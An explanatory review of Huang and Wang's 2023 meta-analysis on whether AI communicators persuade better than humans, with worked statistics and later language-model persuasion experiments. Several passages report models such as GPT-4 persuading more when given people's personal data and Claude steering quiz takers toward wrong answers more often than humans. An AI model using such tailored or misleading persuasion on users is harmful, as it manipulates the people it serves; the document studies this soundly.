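# Huang and Wang's 2023 meta-analysis of whether AI persuades better than humans

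## Before 2023: how experiments compared AI and human persuaders

Huang and Wang's 2023 meta-analysis, *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?*, statistically pooled the results of 121 randomized experiments with 53,977 participants to learn whether people respond differently to AI and human communicators. The paper, published in the *Journal of Communication*, found no significant difference across all outcomes combined, although AI did worse than humans at shaping what people intended to do.

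Huang and Wang counted four outcomes as persuasion: perceptions (such as how credible a message seems), attitudes, behavioral intentions and actual behaviors. In experiments before 2023, "AI" could mean software that turned match statistics into a sports report, a synthetic voice, or just a label attached to otherwise identical material.

That last possibility is important for interpreting the result. An experimenter can change the source label, which is what participants hear or believe about who or what produced a message. The experimenter can also change message authorship, which is who or what actually produced it, whether or not participants know. Changing the label tests whether people respond to a source called AI much as they respond to a person, while changing authorship tests whether AI writes or argues as persuasively as a person. Evidence on one question may be irrelevant to the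 other.

### Three ways to set up the comparison

In the simplest experiments, everyone gets the same thing and only the label differs. In *When Consumers Trust AI Recommendations—or Resist Them*, Longoni and Cian (2020) describe presenting two identical chocolate cakes, one supposedly made with ingredients selected by an AI chocolatier and the other with ingredients selected by a human chocolatier. Each participant ate one and rated it. Participants rated the "AI" cake as healthier but less tasty. Melnick (2020), in *Word-of-machine effect with recommendation engines*, quotes the researchers' figure of 144 participants, all from the University of Virginia campus.

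The strength of a label experiment is that the recipe stays the same, so it cannot explain the gap in the ratings. But the experiment doesn't measure what an AI can do. It works even if no AI chocolatier exists, and if one did exist and made better cakes, the data would not show it.

Researchers ran the same kind of test on news. *Readers' perception of computer-generated news* (Graefe, Haim and colleagues, 2016) describes a 2014 experiment in which van der Kaa and Krahmer gave 232 Dutch speakers a computer-written article on soccer or share prices, with a byline crediting either a computer or a journalist. Ordinary readers rated the article slightly higher under the computer's byline, but the 64 working journalists in the sample found the same text more trustworthy under a journalist's byline. The effect of a byline therefore depends on the reader, and results from one audience may not apply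 to another.

An experiment can measure the effect of authorship by giving readers unlabelled texts, some written by people and some by software. Clerwall did this in 2014 with 46 Swedish students, as Graefe and colleagues recount. Each student read a report of an American football game, written by either a journalist or a program, without being told which. The program's version scored higher on credibility and the journalist's on readability, but the differences were small. The students could not tell which version they had read.

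An unlabelled comparison cannot show how readers would react if they knew who or what wrote the text. Its result also depends on the particular texts compared. Graefe and Bohlken (2020), in *Automated Journalism*, a meta-analysis of 12 such news studies, found large advantages for human writing on quality and readability when readers did not know the source. Graefe and Bohlken drew no conclusion from this, because the human articles may simply have been better. Results about authorship also become outdated quickly because newer software writes differently, while results about labels can become outdated as readers get used to machines.

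The fullest design varies a text's actual source and its byline independently. Graefe and colleagues recruited 986 people from a German online panel in December 2014 and showed each of them a soccer report and a stock-market report. Some texts came from German sports and finance websites and others from a program at a Fraunhofer research institute, and the researchers did not edit any of them. They assigned the bylines separately, which produced all four combinations of human or computer text with a human or computer byline.

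A journalist's byline slightly raised ratings for both human-written and computer-written articles, but the only clear gain was in the readability ratings of the computer-written ones. Who actually wrote the article made more difference. With accurate bylines, the computer's articles scored 3.8 out of 5 on credibility, about a quarter of a point above the journalists', but only 2.2 on readability, compared with 2.9 for the journalists'. An experiment that varied only the byline would have found a slight preference for humans and missed the larger effects of actual authorship.

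Crossing the two factors also let the researchers test Van der Kaa and Krahmer's suggestion that readers expect little of a computer and so rate its text favorably when it turns out decent. If so, a journalist's article should have been rated higher under a false computer byline, but it was rated lower. Graefe and colleagues warned against generalizing from routine factual reports to texts that interpret or argue, and credibility ratings don't measure whether readers changed their minds.

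Many experiments compare only AI text labeled as AI with human text labeled as human. This comparison is useful to a publisher that must disclose its use of AI, but it doesn't show why the ratings differ, because label and authorship change together. An early experiment with a large language model (an AI system trained on large amounts of text that can write messages and hold conversations) shows how much this can mislead. According to the summary in *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* (Chang, Cai and Zhao, 2025), Karinshak and colleagues found that people rated the model's pro-vaccination messages above those of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention when they did not know the sources, but preferred the agency's messages when they did.

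### Why theory predicted opposite results

Researchers had reasons to expect AI communicators to match humans, to beat them and to lose to them.

The case for a match comes from work that Clifford Nass and others began at Stanford in the early 1990s. Nass (1992), in the talk abstract *Computers Are Social Actors*, reported that even people who knew computers well judged them by social rules, such as the rule that praise from others is more valid than self-praise. Nass, Steuer and Tauber (1994), in *Computers are social actors*, gave the idea its standard name. In one politeness experiment from Nass's laboratory, people worked with a computer tutor and then rated it. Those who entered their ratings on the same computer rated it higher than those who answered the same questions on paper or on a computer across the room. They were being polite to the computer, although they denied it. Reeves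 and Nass (1996) called people's dealings with computers and television "fundamentally social and natural". Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, argued that people apply social rules to computers without deciding to.

If that is right, a label should matter little, and comparisons should come out near zero. But this doesn't necessarily follow, because people also apply social rules that divide insiders from outsiders. In *When Artificial Intelligence Voices Human Concerns*, Ni, Wu and Huang (2023) used the same theory to predict that listeners would treat an AI speaker as an outsider and feel less at one with it.

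The case for an AI advantage rests on the machine heuristic, a rule of thumb that machines are more accurate, objective or secure than people. In *Machine Heuristic*, Sundar and Kim (2019) had 160 people book airline tickets through either a machine or a human agent. Users were more willing to give their credit card details to the machine, but only if they already believed in the heuristic. Sundar told Penn State that the type of agent made no difference to the others. This is good evidence that an interface can trigger a belief people already hold. However, the study measured willingness to share credit card details, and people who trust a machine with private information may not find it much more persuasive on an issue such as taxes.

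Algorithm aversion, by contrast, is a tendency to distrust algorithmic decisions or advice even when the algorithm outperforms the human alternative. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey introduced the term in 2015. The literature review in *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* lists university admissions, hiring, medical treatment and stock forecasts among the areas where researchers have found it, both in hypothetical scenarios and after people had watched the algorithm perform. Researchers have also found the opposite, algorithm appreciation, in which people welcome a machine's speed or objectivity. The review in *Me vs. the machine?* suggests that which of the two occurs depends on the type of task.

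Longoni and Cian's work makes that suggestion more specific. They use the term "word-of-machine" effect for people's belief that AI is more competent than humans when practical qualities matter, and less competent when taste and experience matter. Participants who imagined buying a winter coat leaned toward an AI assistant the more they cared about features such as breathability, and toward a human the more they cared about how the coat would feel to own and wear. The cake results fit the same pattern, since participants in the same tasting judged the AI-recommended cake healthier but less tasty. Longoni and Cian stress that the belief need not be true. They also found that people who wanted advice fitted to their unique preferences resisted AI regardless of the product.

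All of these theories describe what people do when they think they are dealing with a machine. None of them predicts whether an unlabelled AI text would be more persuasive than a human one, which depends on how well the system writes.

### What an average of zero can hide

To combine experiments that used different rating scales, a meta-analyst first converts each result into an effect size. Take an invented experiment in which 100 people read an appeal under an AI label, 100 read the same appeal under a human label, and everyone then reports an attitude on a seven-point scale. The mean is 4.8 in the AI group and 5.0 in the human group, and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread, is 1.25 in both. Cohen's *d* is the difference between the means divided by the pooled standard deviation:

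*d* = (4.8 − 5.0) / 1.25 = −0.16

When the human mean is subtracted from the AI mean, positive values favor AI and negative values favor humans. Some authors, including Graefe and Bohlken, subtract in the opposite order. Some studies use Hedges' *g*, which is the same quantity with a slight correction for small samples.

Chance affects who is assigned to which group, so the estimate needs a margin of error. With 100 people per group, the standard error of *d* is about 0.14, and a 95% confidence interval extends about twice that far on either side of the estimate, from −0.44 to 0.12. If researchers repeated the experiment many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true difference. This interval includes zero, so the result is not statistically significant. But it also includes −0.4, a disadvantage large enough to matter to a campaign, so the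 experiment does not show that there is no difference.

Pooling studies narrows the margin of error. The usual method is to average their effect sizes, weighting each study by one divided by its variance (the square of its standard error). An experiment with 400 people per group therefore counts about four times as much as one with 100. This works very well when the studies all estimate the same underlying difference.

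Now suppose two more experiments, again with 100 people per group, find effects of +0.3 and −0.3. Their confidence intervals run from 0.02 to 0.58 and from −0.58 to −0.02, so both effects are statistically significant. The weighted average is zero, even though AI was more persuasive than humans in one experiment and less persuasive in the other.

Statisticians call such variation between studies heterogeneity, and the usual measure of it is *I*², the share of the observed variation that chance does not explain. To calculate it, one takes each study's squared distance from the pooled average, multiplies it by the study's weight and adds up the results to get a total called *Q*. Then

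*I*² = (*Q* − *df*) / *Q*

where *df* is the number of studies minus one. Here *Q* is about 8.9 and *df* is 1, which makes *I*² about 89%. The heterogeneity should also widen the margin around the average. A calculation that assumes one true effect gives an interval of −0.20 to 0.20 for the pair, while a common method that lets the true effect vary from study to study gives roughly −0.59 to 0.59.

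When heterogeneity is high, analysts look for a moderator, a feature of a study that may change the size or direction of the effect. If the experiment at +0.3 was about mortgages and the one at −0.3 was about perfume, the topic could be a moderator. But the mortgage experiment may also have had older participants, or used a chatbot where the perfume experiment used a leaflet. Each experiment randomly assigned people to groups, but nobody randomly assigned topics to experiments, so comparing studies can suggest a moderator to investigate but can't show that it caused the difference.

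In Graefe and Bohlken's news studies, the results varied with the experimental design. The pooled difference in credibility between human and automated articles was 0.0, but the average was −0.3 in comparisons that isolated the byline or the text and +0.5 in comparisons of honestly labelled articles (positive values favor the machine). Only the pattern deserves any weight, because the sizes look inflated. One readability figure reaches 5.1, which would leave almost no overlap between the two groups' ratings.

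Effects can also cancel out within a single experiment. Ni and colleagues had 397 people listen to climate information in either an AI voice or a human one, and the two voices were equally effective at raising concern and the intention to act. But listeners felt less kinship with the AI voice, which lowered their concern, and found it more frightening, which raised their concern. A meta-analyst who recorded only the overall difference would count this experiment as a null result.

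## The 2023 study: its method, its overall result and its moderators

Huang and Wang sorted the AI systems in the 121 experiments into four roles. *The Era of AI*, a summary from City University of Hong Kong, where Huang teaches, gives examples of each. Conversers talk with people, as chatbots, virtual assistants and smart speakers do. Creators, such as robot journalists, virtual influencers and programs that generate artwork, make content. Curators, such as fact-checkers, recommendation systems and content moderators, select or check content. Contemplators, such as AI doctors and automated decision makers, make judgments.

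Huang and Wang define persuasion broadly enough to include perceptions and attitudes, such as whether people find a content moderator's decision to remove a post fair or an art generator's picture good. Their meta-analysis therefore includes systems that few people would call persuaders, and its subject is much wider than AI arguing over vaccines or gun control.

Huang and Wang presented the paper at the International Communication Association's conference in Toronto on 26 May 2023. The *Journal of Communication* published it online on 9 August and in print that December (volume 73, issue 6). ChatGPT had been public for less than six months at the time of the conference, so the meta-analysis can include hardly any experiments with chatbots of that kind.

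The abstract and CityU's summary give the direction of the main results but no pooled effect sizes, confidence intervals or *I*² values. They also omit the rules for including studies, the date the search ended, the number of effect sizes behind each outcome, and how many experiments varied the source label, the message authorship or both. Neither mentions a check for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favor striking results. It is hard to guess which way such a bias would push this average, because an advantage for AI, an advantage for humans and no difference would each support some theory.

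### The overall result

In the abstract, Huang and Wang call AI agents "as persuasive as humans" overall. A non-significant difference alone does not justify that wording.

A Bayes factor measures how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another, so it can help distinguish evidence of no difference from a lack of evidence. Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025) used Bayes factors in *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, a meta-analysis of how people treat artificial and human partners. They found no significant difference in behavioral trust, such as relying on a partner under uncertainty, or in subjective trust, such as rating a partner as reliable. The Bayesian analysis strongly supported "no difference" in behavioral trust but was ambiguous about subjective trust.

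Another way is an equivalence test, in which the researchers first name the smallest difference they would care about, say 0.1 standard deviations in either direction. They conclude that the two sides are equivalent only if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within those limits.

The accessible figures do not show whether Huang and Wang's result would pass the equivalence test above, but the size of the pool allows a rough calculation. This assumes that each experiment compared two equal groups and contributed one effect size. If all 121 experiments measured the same true difference, 53,977 participants would be enough to estimate it to within about 0.02 standard deviations. But the true effect almost certainly varied between experiments. Even if it varied with a standard deviation of 0.4, which is a lot and would make *I*² about 95%, the 95% interval around the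 average would extend only about 0.07 in each direction. An average of exactly zero would then pass the test, but an average of −0.05 would fail it, even though it would not differ significantly from zero.

Going by these illustrative numbers, this many experiments would probably have revealed a large average advantage for either AI or humans. This supports Huang and Wang by making "as persuasive as humans" a more reasonable description of the average than it would be after one small experiment.

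The average describes individual cases poorly. If true effects varied that much around an average of zero, about a third of the experiments would have a true effect larger than 0.4 in either direction. A health agency choosing between a doctor and a chatbot would learn very little from the average.

In its summary, CityU interprets the overall result as a sign that people apply the same social rules to AI as to other people. But favorable and unfavorable reactions to machines could cancel out and produce the same average. Social rules also cannot explain a tie between unlabelled texts. Because the average combines experiments that vary the label with experiments that vary who wrote the text, it cannot show whether AI argues as well as people do.

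Still, breadth is useful because a single experiment's result can depend on an irritating synthetic voice or a badly written leaflet, and averaging over 121 experiments reduces the effect of such accidents. Narrower pools answer a clearer question, but with less evidence. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* used strict rules that left only 12 effect sizes from seven publications, which is very little evidence for working out when the results change.

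### Why intentions might differ from the other outcomes

When Huang and Wang analyzed each outcome separately, humans had a significant advantage only on behavioral intentions. For perceptions, attitudes and actual behaviors, the gap between AI and humans was not significant. A natural reading is that AI can change what people think but has trouble getting them to commit to acting.

That reading needs a direct comparison between outcomes, not just a significant result for one and a non-significant result for the other. For example, if the pooled effect on intentions were −0.12 with a standard error of 0.05, and the effect on behaviors were −0.08 with a less precise standard error of 0.08, only the first would be significant. But the gap between them would be 0.04, with a margin of error of about 0.18 either way if the two estimates were independent. There would be no good evidence that AI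 did worse on intentions than on behaviors.

The combination is also odd because, under the theory that Chang and colleagues use in their study of antismoking messages, intentions are an important predictor of later behavior, so a communicator that is worse at producing intentions should usually be worse at changing behavior. Perhaps AI was worse at both, and the behavioral data were too noisy to show it. Perhaps the experiments that measured intentions involved different topics or kinds of AI. Or people may be reluctant to tell a researcher that they would follow a machine's advice, and then follow it anyway.

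Individual experiments show mixed results across outcomes. Ni and colleagues describe consumer research in which a human voice produced stronger purchase intentions than an AI voice. They also cite work in which the two voices were equally good at winning trust and improving attitudes toward university-wide exams. However, the consumer and exam research differ in many ways besides the outcome measured. A better test would measure attitudes, intentions and behavior in the same people after the same message.

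None of this undermines the finding that AI is worse than humans at shaping intentions, since that finding doesn't depend on the results for other outcomes. But the difference between that result and those for the other outcomes remains unproven.

### Whether perceptions measure persuasion

A person can find a speaker credible and still keep the same opinions. So the more of the pooled effect sizes came from ratings of credibility or quality, the less the overall average measures changes in opinion.

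People's ratings of how persuasive a message is are a poor substitute for measuring its effect. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), a review of persuasion and deception by large language models, reports that the perceived and actual effectiveness of arguments are relatively weakly related. A reader may admire an argument for a view they already hold, or be persuaded by one they found clumsy.

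Chang and colleagues' own experiment shows that a source can be rated more credible without being more persuasive. They recruited 480 American smokers and gave most of them a 500-word message about the lesser-known harms of smoking, such as blindness and hip fractures. ChatGPT wrote every message. An introduction in large bold type credited the campaign either to artificial intelligence or to a coalition of smoking cessation experts and creative writers. Participants rated the human experts as more credible, but the label had no significant effect on any other outcome, including how risky people thought smoking was and whether they intended to quit. A meta-analyst who used only the credibility ratings would therefore record an advantage for humans, even though the experiment found no significant difference in intentions to quit.

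The experiment also shows that some perceptions are closer to persuasion than others. A fifth group read about how tobacco plants grow. Compared with that group, the smokers who read about health harms thought those harms were more likely to happen to them. Most people would call this change in belief persuasion, but the same messages did not significantly strengthen intentions to quit. The category of perceptions mixes quite different things, since it includes both the credibility of a source and the danger of smoking.

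The best defense of using credibility is that it may contribute to persuasion. Kim (2025), in *Persuasion in the Era of Distrust*, tested this with 1,435 people and articles about the effects of climate change in Miami. Whether an article was credited to an AI or a human had no direct effect on persuasion. However, readers found the human-credited articles more credible, and Kim's analysis linked this credibility to better persuasive outcomes. The link is suggestive, but Kim randomly assigned only the author labels, not perceived credibility. Readers who already agreed with an article may have found it more credible for that reason.

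In *AI vs. Human Voices* (2023), an experiment on debunking myths about COVID-19 vaccination, listeners found the human voice more credible than the AI voice, and it also influenced their attitudes more. The human voice's advantage was greater when the message told a story, but differences in credibility did not explain that increase. Measuring credibility is therefore useful, but it does not replace measuring attitudes.

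Zhou and colleagues make a related criticism of an older review, which combined perceptions, feelings, task performance and physiological measures in one analysis of "social influence". Such pooling can hide differences between outcomes. In Zhou and colleagues' own results, people judged artificial partners less competent and less likeable than human ones, but their ratings of qualities such as rapport and empathy did not differ significantly between the two. The same objection applies to Huang and Wang's overall average, but they also reported the four outcomes separately, and those results are more useful than the combined one.

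Even "perceptions" may be too broad a category. Wang and Huang, in *The Impact of Machine Authorship on News Audience Perceptions*, pooled 30 experiments on news and found that machine authorship slightly lowered credibility. This is consistent with the larger study's null result for perceptions, because credibility is one kind of perception and a small disadvantage in news could disappear in an average that also covers chatbots, doctors and recommendation systems.

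### What the moderators can show

Huang and Wang examined whether the results varied with five moderators: the AI's role, the direction of communication, the experimental setting, and the participants' gender and age. Testing each moderator on the overall result and on all four outcomes would take 25 tests. If no moderator mattered and the tests were independent, there would be a 72% chance that at least one test came out significant at the 5% level.

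Zhou and colleagues handled this problem more cautiously. They ran moderator analyses only for types of response that at least ten studies had measured. In their main text, they reported only moderators that passed both the usual significance test and a Bayesian threshold. These rules make it harder for a handful of unusual studies to produce a chance finding, though they don't eliminate the risk.

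Huang and Wang had good reasons to look for some of these patterns, so those patterns deserve more confidence than ones found by searching through every available variable. Earlier results had varied widely with the AI's role, according to CityU, and theories about trust in machines give a reason to expect differences between reading a message and holding a conversation. This argument supports the findings on role and direction better than the finding on age.

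**Role.** AI was less persuasive than humans in the contemplator role, which includes AI doctors and decision makers. CityU's summary doesn't explain why and leaves the question to future research. Algorithm aversion is an obvious possible explanation.

AI's weakness as a contemplator and its weakness on intentions could also be the same finding, if the pooled experiments tended to measure different outcomes for different roles. Researchers studying an AI doctor may be more likely to ask whether patients would follow its advice, which is an intention, while those studying a robot journalist may be more likely to ask whether the article is credible, which is a perception. Separating the two effects would require comparing the roles within each outcome, for instance by looking only at experiments that measured intentions.

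Huang and Wang classified each comparison by direction of communication, as either one-way or two-way. Chang and colleagues give AI newscasts as an example of one-way communication and live chats as an example of two-way communication. AI had a greater effect than humans on actual behavior in one-way communication, but not in two-way communication. CityU attributes this to people acting on the machine heuristic when they only receive a message, a tendency that seems to disappear once they can interact with the system.

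The explanation is plausible where people recognize the source as AI. But the chatbots of the time may also have been bad at conversation. A newscast can sound competent throughout, while a scripted chatbot's limits are obvious as soon as it misunderstands a simple question. If that explains the missing advantage in two-way communication, better software could change the result.

The difference between one-way and two-way communication also needs a direct test, for the same reason as the contrast between intentions and behaviors. CityU says the direction of communication makes a difference, which suggests that Huang and Wang made the comparison, but it gives no figures. An experiment could go further by randomly assigning people to read an adviser's advice or discuss it with the adviser, who would be either an AI or a human. This would remove the differences in topic and audience that complicate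 comparisons between studies.

**Setting and gender.** The abstract lists experimental settings and demographic groups among the sources of variation. Neither the abstract nor CityU's summary specifies which settings favored AI or how gender changed the results, so there is no specific claim to assess.

Humans had a larger advantage over AI on perceptions and intentions in samples aged 25 to 40 than in other age groups. CityU suggests that millennials have relatively little confidence in AI, citing qualitative evidence that they question its usefulness and worry about misuse of their personal data.

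This explanation treats a difference between samples as a difference between people. Meta-analysts usually know only the average age of each sample, and a sample with an average age of 32 can include students and pensioners. Age also tends to vary with the method of recruitment. Undergraduate samples have an average age of around 20, while paid online panels often average in the thirties. If researchers mostly tested recommendation systems on students and AI doctors on online panels, the older samples would show a larger human advantage even if age had no effect.

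Concern about personal data also doesn't easily explain the results of many of the pooled studies. It might make someone reluctant to confide in a chatbot, but it is less clear why it would make a computer-written football report less credible.

Published papers often provide only sample averages, so the comparison was reasonable. Researchers could check the result by obtaining the original data and comparing younger and older participants within the same experiment, where everyone saw the same AI and the same human.

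## 2023 to 2025: how the result was cited and what the first LLM comparisons found

### How later papers used the result

Two papers that cite Huang and Wang treat the result very differently. In their 2025 study of antismoking messages, Chang and colleagues ask whether persuasive messages written by AI can work, and answer by summarizing the 2023 meta-analysis. Their summary is accurate and includes the weaker effect on intentions. But the meta-analysis only partly answers their question, because it also pools experiments on recommendation systems and content moderators, which don't write persuasive messages.

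Chang and colleagues return to the meta-analysis when interpreting their own results. The warnings raised smokers' sense of risk without significantly strengthening their intentions to quit, a pattern Chang and colleagues considered somewhat consistent with Huang and Wang's separate results for perceptions and intentions. The resemblance is superficial, because Huang and Wang found a gap between AI and humans, whereas ChatGPT wrote every message in this experiment. A message by a human expert might also have failed to change intentions, especially as 69% of the participants smoked every day and each read only one message.

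The experiment does compare AI with humans through its labels, which credited the campaign to either human experts or AI. Credibility averaged 5.85 on a seven-point scale under the human-expert label and 5.49 under the AI label, a gap of about 0.3 standard deviations. Intentions to quit were almost identical (*p* = 0.97). Huang and Wang found an AI disadvantage on intentions, but this result doesn't refute it. With about 385 people reading the labeled warnings, the margin of error is roughly 0.2 standard deviations either way, so the experiment could easily have missed a disadvantage of 0.1.

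Zhou and colleagues listed four earlier reviews in the 2025 preprint of their work on human and artificial partners, but not Huang and Wang's. They added it in the published version, *A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2026), and criticized its broad definition of persuasion. Some of the pooled studies, they point out, measured how pleasant or trustworthy a communicator seemed. Counting such ratings as persuasion is a familiar problem. They also object that many participants only judged a finished piece of work and never interacted with anyone. This matters for a review of interactions, but less for the study of persuasion, since a leaflet can change the mind of someone who cannot reply.

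### Why the 2023 average is not a score for language models

Between Huang and Wang's 2023 meta-analysis and a 2025 experiment in which a chatbot was more persuasive than people, the software improved enormously, but the comparison also changed. The meta-analysis covered a mixture of robots, recommendation systems, virtual influencers and labels, while the experiment tested a single model arguing with a person. The 2023 null result is therefore a poor baseline for later models, and the two results together don't show that AI overtook humans in two years.

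Suppose, for illustration, that an AI label makes any message 0.1 standard deviations less persuasive, and that a certain language model writes messages that are 0.2 standard deviations more persuasive than people's. Experiments that vary only the label will measure an effect of −0.1, those that compare unlabelled texts will measure +0.2, and those that compare honestly labelled texts will measure +0.1. Pooling two label experiments for every unlabelled comparison would give an average of exactly zero, and a different mix would give a different average for the same model.

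### The first meta-analysis of language models against people

Lukas Hölbling, Sebastian Maier and Stefan Feuerriegel took up the narrower question in *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models*, published in December 2025. They searched five databases for papers from after December 2022 to 22 May 2025 and found 199 records, including 87 duplicates. They rejected 63 of the remaining 112 based on titles and abstracts. Of the 49 papers they read in full, 38 had an unsuitable design and four lacked the necessary statistics. That left seven papers, with 12 effect sizes and 17,422 participants.

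Hölbling and colleagues included only experiments that compared a language model's messages or conversation directly with a human's. When a paper reported several outcomes, they chose the one closest to a real change in belief or behavior. For two of the 12 effects, the closest available outcome was a rating of how effective a message seemed.

Hölbling and colleagues present their work as the first meta-analysis to compare how persuasive language models and people are. Their 74 references do not include Huang and Wang's 2023 paper, which is a little surprising because its title matches the search terms that Hölbling and colleagues list in their preprint. Still, the claim to be first is fair, since Huang and Wang were not studying language models in particular.

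The pooled effect was *g* = 0.02 in the language models' favor, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.048 to 0.093. The whole interval lies within 0.1 of zero, so the average would pass an equivalence test with bounds of ±0.1. However, most of the effects come in pairs, each from a single paper, and if the effects within a pair are not independent, the true margin of error is wider.

Individual comparisons varied a good deal (*I*² = 76%). Estimated from the published interval and the sample sizes, the standard deviation of the true effects seems to be about 0.1. A similar new experiment could therefore plausibly have a true effect anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.25. This range is much narrower than one would expect from a pool as mixed as Huang and Wang's, but the difference between its ends would still matter to a campaign.

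Hölbling and colleagues found no moderator that was significant on its own. Neither the model family (*p* = 0.60) nor the topic (*p* = 0.34) made a clear difference. Single messages did slightly worse than conversations, by 0.05, but not significantly so (*p* = 0.53).

When Hölbling and colleagues put all three moderators into one statistical model, it explained 82% of the variation between studies, and the disadvantage of single messages grew from 0.05 to 0.49. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 now looked significantly more persuasive than GPT-4, which is hard to believe. They warn that the model may be overfitted, meaning that it is flexible enough to fit the quirks of a few studies. The warning is justified, because the 12 effects fall into only seven combinations of model family, format and topic, and the statistical model has six adjustable numbers to fit them. Every GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 effect comes from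 a single message and every Claude effect from a conversation. Only GPT-4 appears in both formats, and its conversations were about politics while its single messages were about health.

When Hölbling and colleagues added the studies in chronological order, the average moved from a slight human advantage toward zero. Better models could explain this, but the newer studies also used more conversations.

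Even strict inclusion rules did not isolate the models' persuasive ability. Nearly half of the participants come from one paper, Chen and colleagues' *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025). Its first study used a three-minute video for the human side and a chatbot for the AI side. The two were about equally persuasive, both immediately and five weeks later. This result can help a campaign choose between a video and a chatbot, but it can't separate the effect of using AI from the effect of chatting instead of watching.

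Both analyses found null results, but either result could be true without the other, because Hölbling and colleagues' average depends much more than Huang and Wang's on what the models and people wrote. The newer analysis also can't be used to check Huang and Wang's most distinctive result, because only one of its 12 effects concerns behavioral intentions.

### Two experiments behind the average

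In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues recruited 900 people in the United States to debate either another participant or GPT-4 in writing. Each debate lasted about ten minutes, with an opening, a rebuttal and a conclusion, and covered a question such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. The researchers assigned sides at random. In half of the conditions, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition on a five-point scale before and after the debate.

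GPT-4 did best when it had the personal data. Compared with a human opponent who had no data, it raised participants' odds of agreeing more with their opponent by 81% (95% confidence interval 26% to 161%), which would turn a 50% chance into a 64% chance. Without the data, GPT-4 raised the odds by only 22% (95% confidence interval −16% to 77%). Humans did no better with the data than without it. Under a standard conversion, the two GPT-4 results correspond to Cohen's *d* values of about 0.33 and 0.11.

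GPT-4's advantage looks smaller in absolute terms. In every condition except the one where GPT-4 had personal data, people tended to finish the debate leaning further toward the side they had argued. Part of GPT-4's advantage was therefore that its opponents did not shift in this way.

Salvi and colleagues did not tell participants whether their opponent was a human or an AI, but about three quarters of those who debated GPT-4 guessed correctly. People who believed their opponent was an AI moved further toward its position than people who believed it was human. They may have found it easier to concede to a machine, or the quality of the arguments may have made them suspect they were debating an AI. When the analysis accounted for these beliefs, the advantage of GPT-4 with personal data fell from 81% to 70%, which suggests that most of the advantage came from the arguments.

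The human debaters were ordinary participants with limited time, and their pay did not depend on winning. Salvi and colleagues suggested testing experienced debaters and campaigners, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) later compared AI with experts.

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, addressed the problem of motivation by paying human persuaders for success. Hölbling and colleagues used an earlier version, which had Philipp Schoenegger as first author. In the main experiment, 888 people took a quiz of ten questions with two possible answers each, and earned money for correct answers. 180 worked alone, 354 chatted with a human persuader and 354 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Persuaders were randomly assigned to argue for the right or wrong answer on each question. Quiz takers knew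 that their partner could be a person or an AI.

Participants chose the answer that Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for the human persuaders. The gap was larger when the persuaders argued for the wrong answer (45.7% against 35.4%) than for the right one (88.6% against 85.1%). Right answers left less room for improvement, since people working alone already got about 70% of the questions right.

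This is strong evidence that Claude could beat motivated amateurs at this task. But the task is closer to taking advice on a fact than to changing one's mind about abortion or taxes. Claude wrote about 70 words per question and the humans 14, so some of its advantage may have come from saying more. In an exploratory analysis, Liu and colleagues found that words of extreme certainty, such as "completely", accounted for some of the advantage, while the number of words had no clear effect of its own. But they did not vary the wording at random, so these words may just accompany something else that makes Claude convincing.

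Claude's lead also shrank during the quiz. It started at about 13 percentage points and fell by about one point with each further question, while the human persuaders' results held steady. The decline came mainly from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer, so people may have been learning to distrust it. An experiment with only one question would have overstated how large Claude's advantage was across a longer exchange.

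A follow-up with another model, DeepSeek v3, found a weaker effect. People followed its advice 62.6% of the time, compared with 59.3% for humans on the same types of question, and the difference was not significant. DeepSeek was, however, more persuasive than humans when arguing for wrong answers. The DeepSeek comparison is less reliable than the one with Claude because the human figures came from the first experiment, and participants were not randomly assigned between the two experiments.

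Claude's overall lead of 7.6 points is about 0.38 standard deviations when measured against the spread of people's scores on the whole quiz, but only about 0.16 against the spread of single yes-or-no answers. Hölbling and colleagues' combined model instead implies a slight human advantage in this experiment. It starts at 0.44 for GPT-4 in a conversation about health, then subtracts 0.27 for a quiz and 0.24 for Claude, which leaves −0.07. Either the model fits this experiment badly, or Hölbling and colleagues recorded the result differently from how Liu and colleagues report it. In both cases, the meta-analysis's estimates for particular AI models and topics are poor guides to how persuasive an AI will be.

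### Later meta-analyses of how people respond to AI sources

Salvi and colleagues and Liu and colleagues left participants to guess whether they were dealing with an AI. Chen and colleagues tested disclosure by having the chatbot identify itself as human to some people and as AI to others. In that setting, the label had very little immediate effect on persuasion, with a difference of 0.00 scale points and a standard error of 0.033. Meta-analyses of other AI sources have found less uniform results.

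Wang and Huang, whose 30 news experiments showed a small loss of credibility for machine authorship, found no overall effect on how readers evaluated the news, in line with the 2023 null result for perceptions. But evaluations were significantly worse for machine authorship when the articles covered social and political topics rather than environmental ones. They were also worse when a machine really had written the article. In Graefe and colleagues' experiment, a journalist's byline raised readability ratings most for computer-written articles, which suggests that a machine label may do more damage when readers see flaws in the text. If so, the penalty could shrink as the writing improves.

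The results for virtual influencers, computer-generated characters that promote products on social media, are less favorable to AI. Looi, Chu and Liu (2025), in *Integrating Frameworks in Human-Computer Interaction*, pooled 75 experiments with 27,711 participants and found that these characters were generally less persuasive than human influencers, particularly on perceptions and attitudes. Huang and Wang found no significant difference on either outcome. The two results are compatible because virtual influencers are only one kind of AI in the 2023 pool. The 2025 finding also has little to do with how well AI argues, since a human marketing team could write everything a virtual influencer posts.

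Looi and colleagues found the disadvantage when a character had few followers or when the experiment did not show a follower count. Visible popularity may therefore make up for being artificial. In a separate analysis of 29 experiments, human-like characters were more persuasive than anime-like ones.

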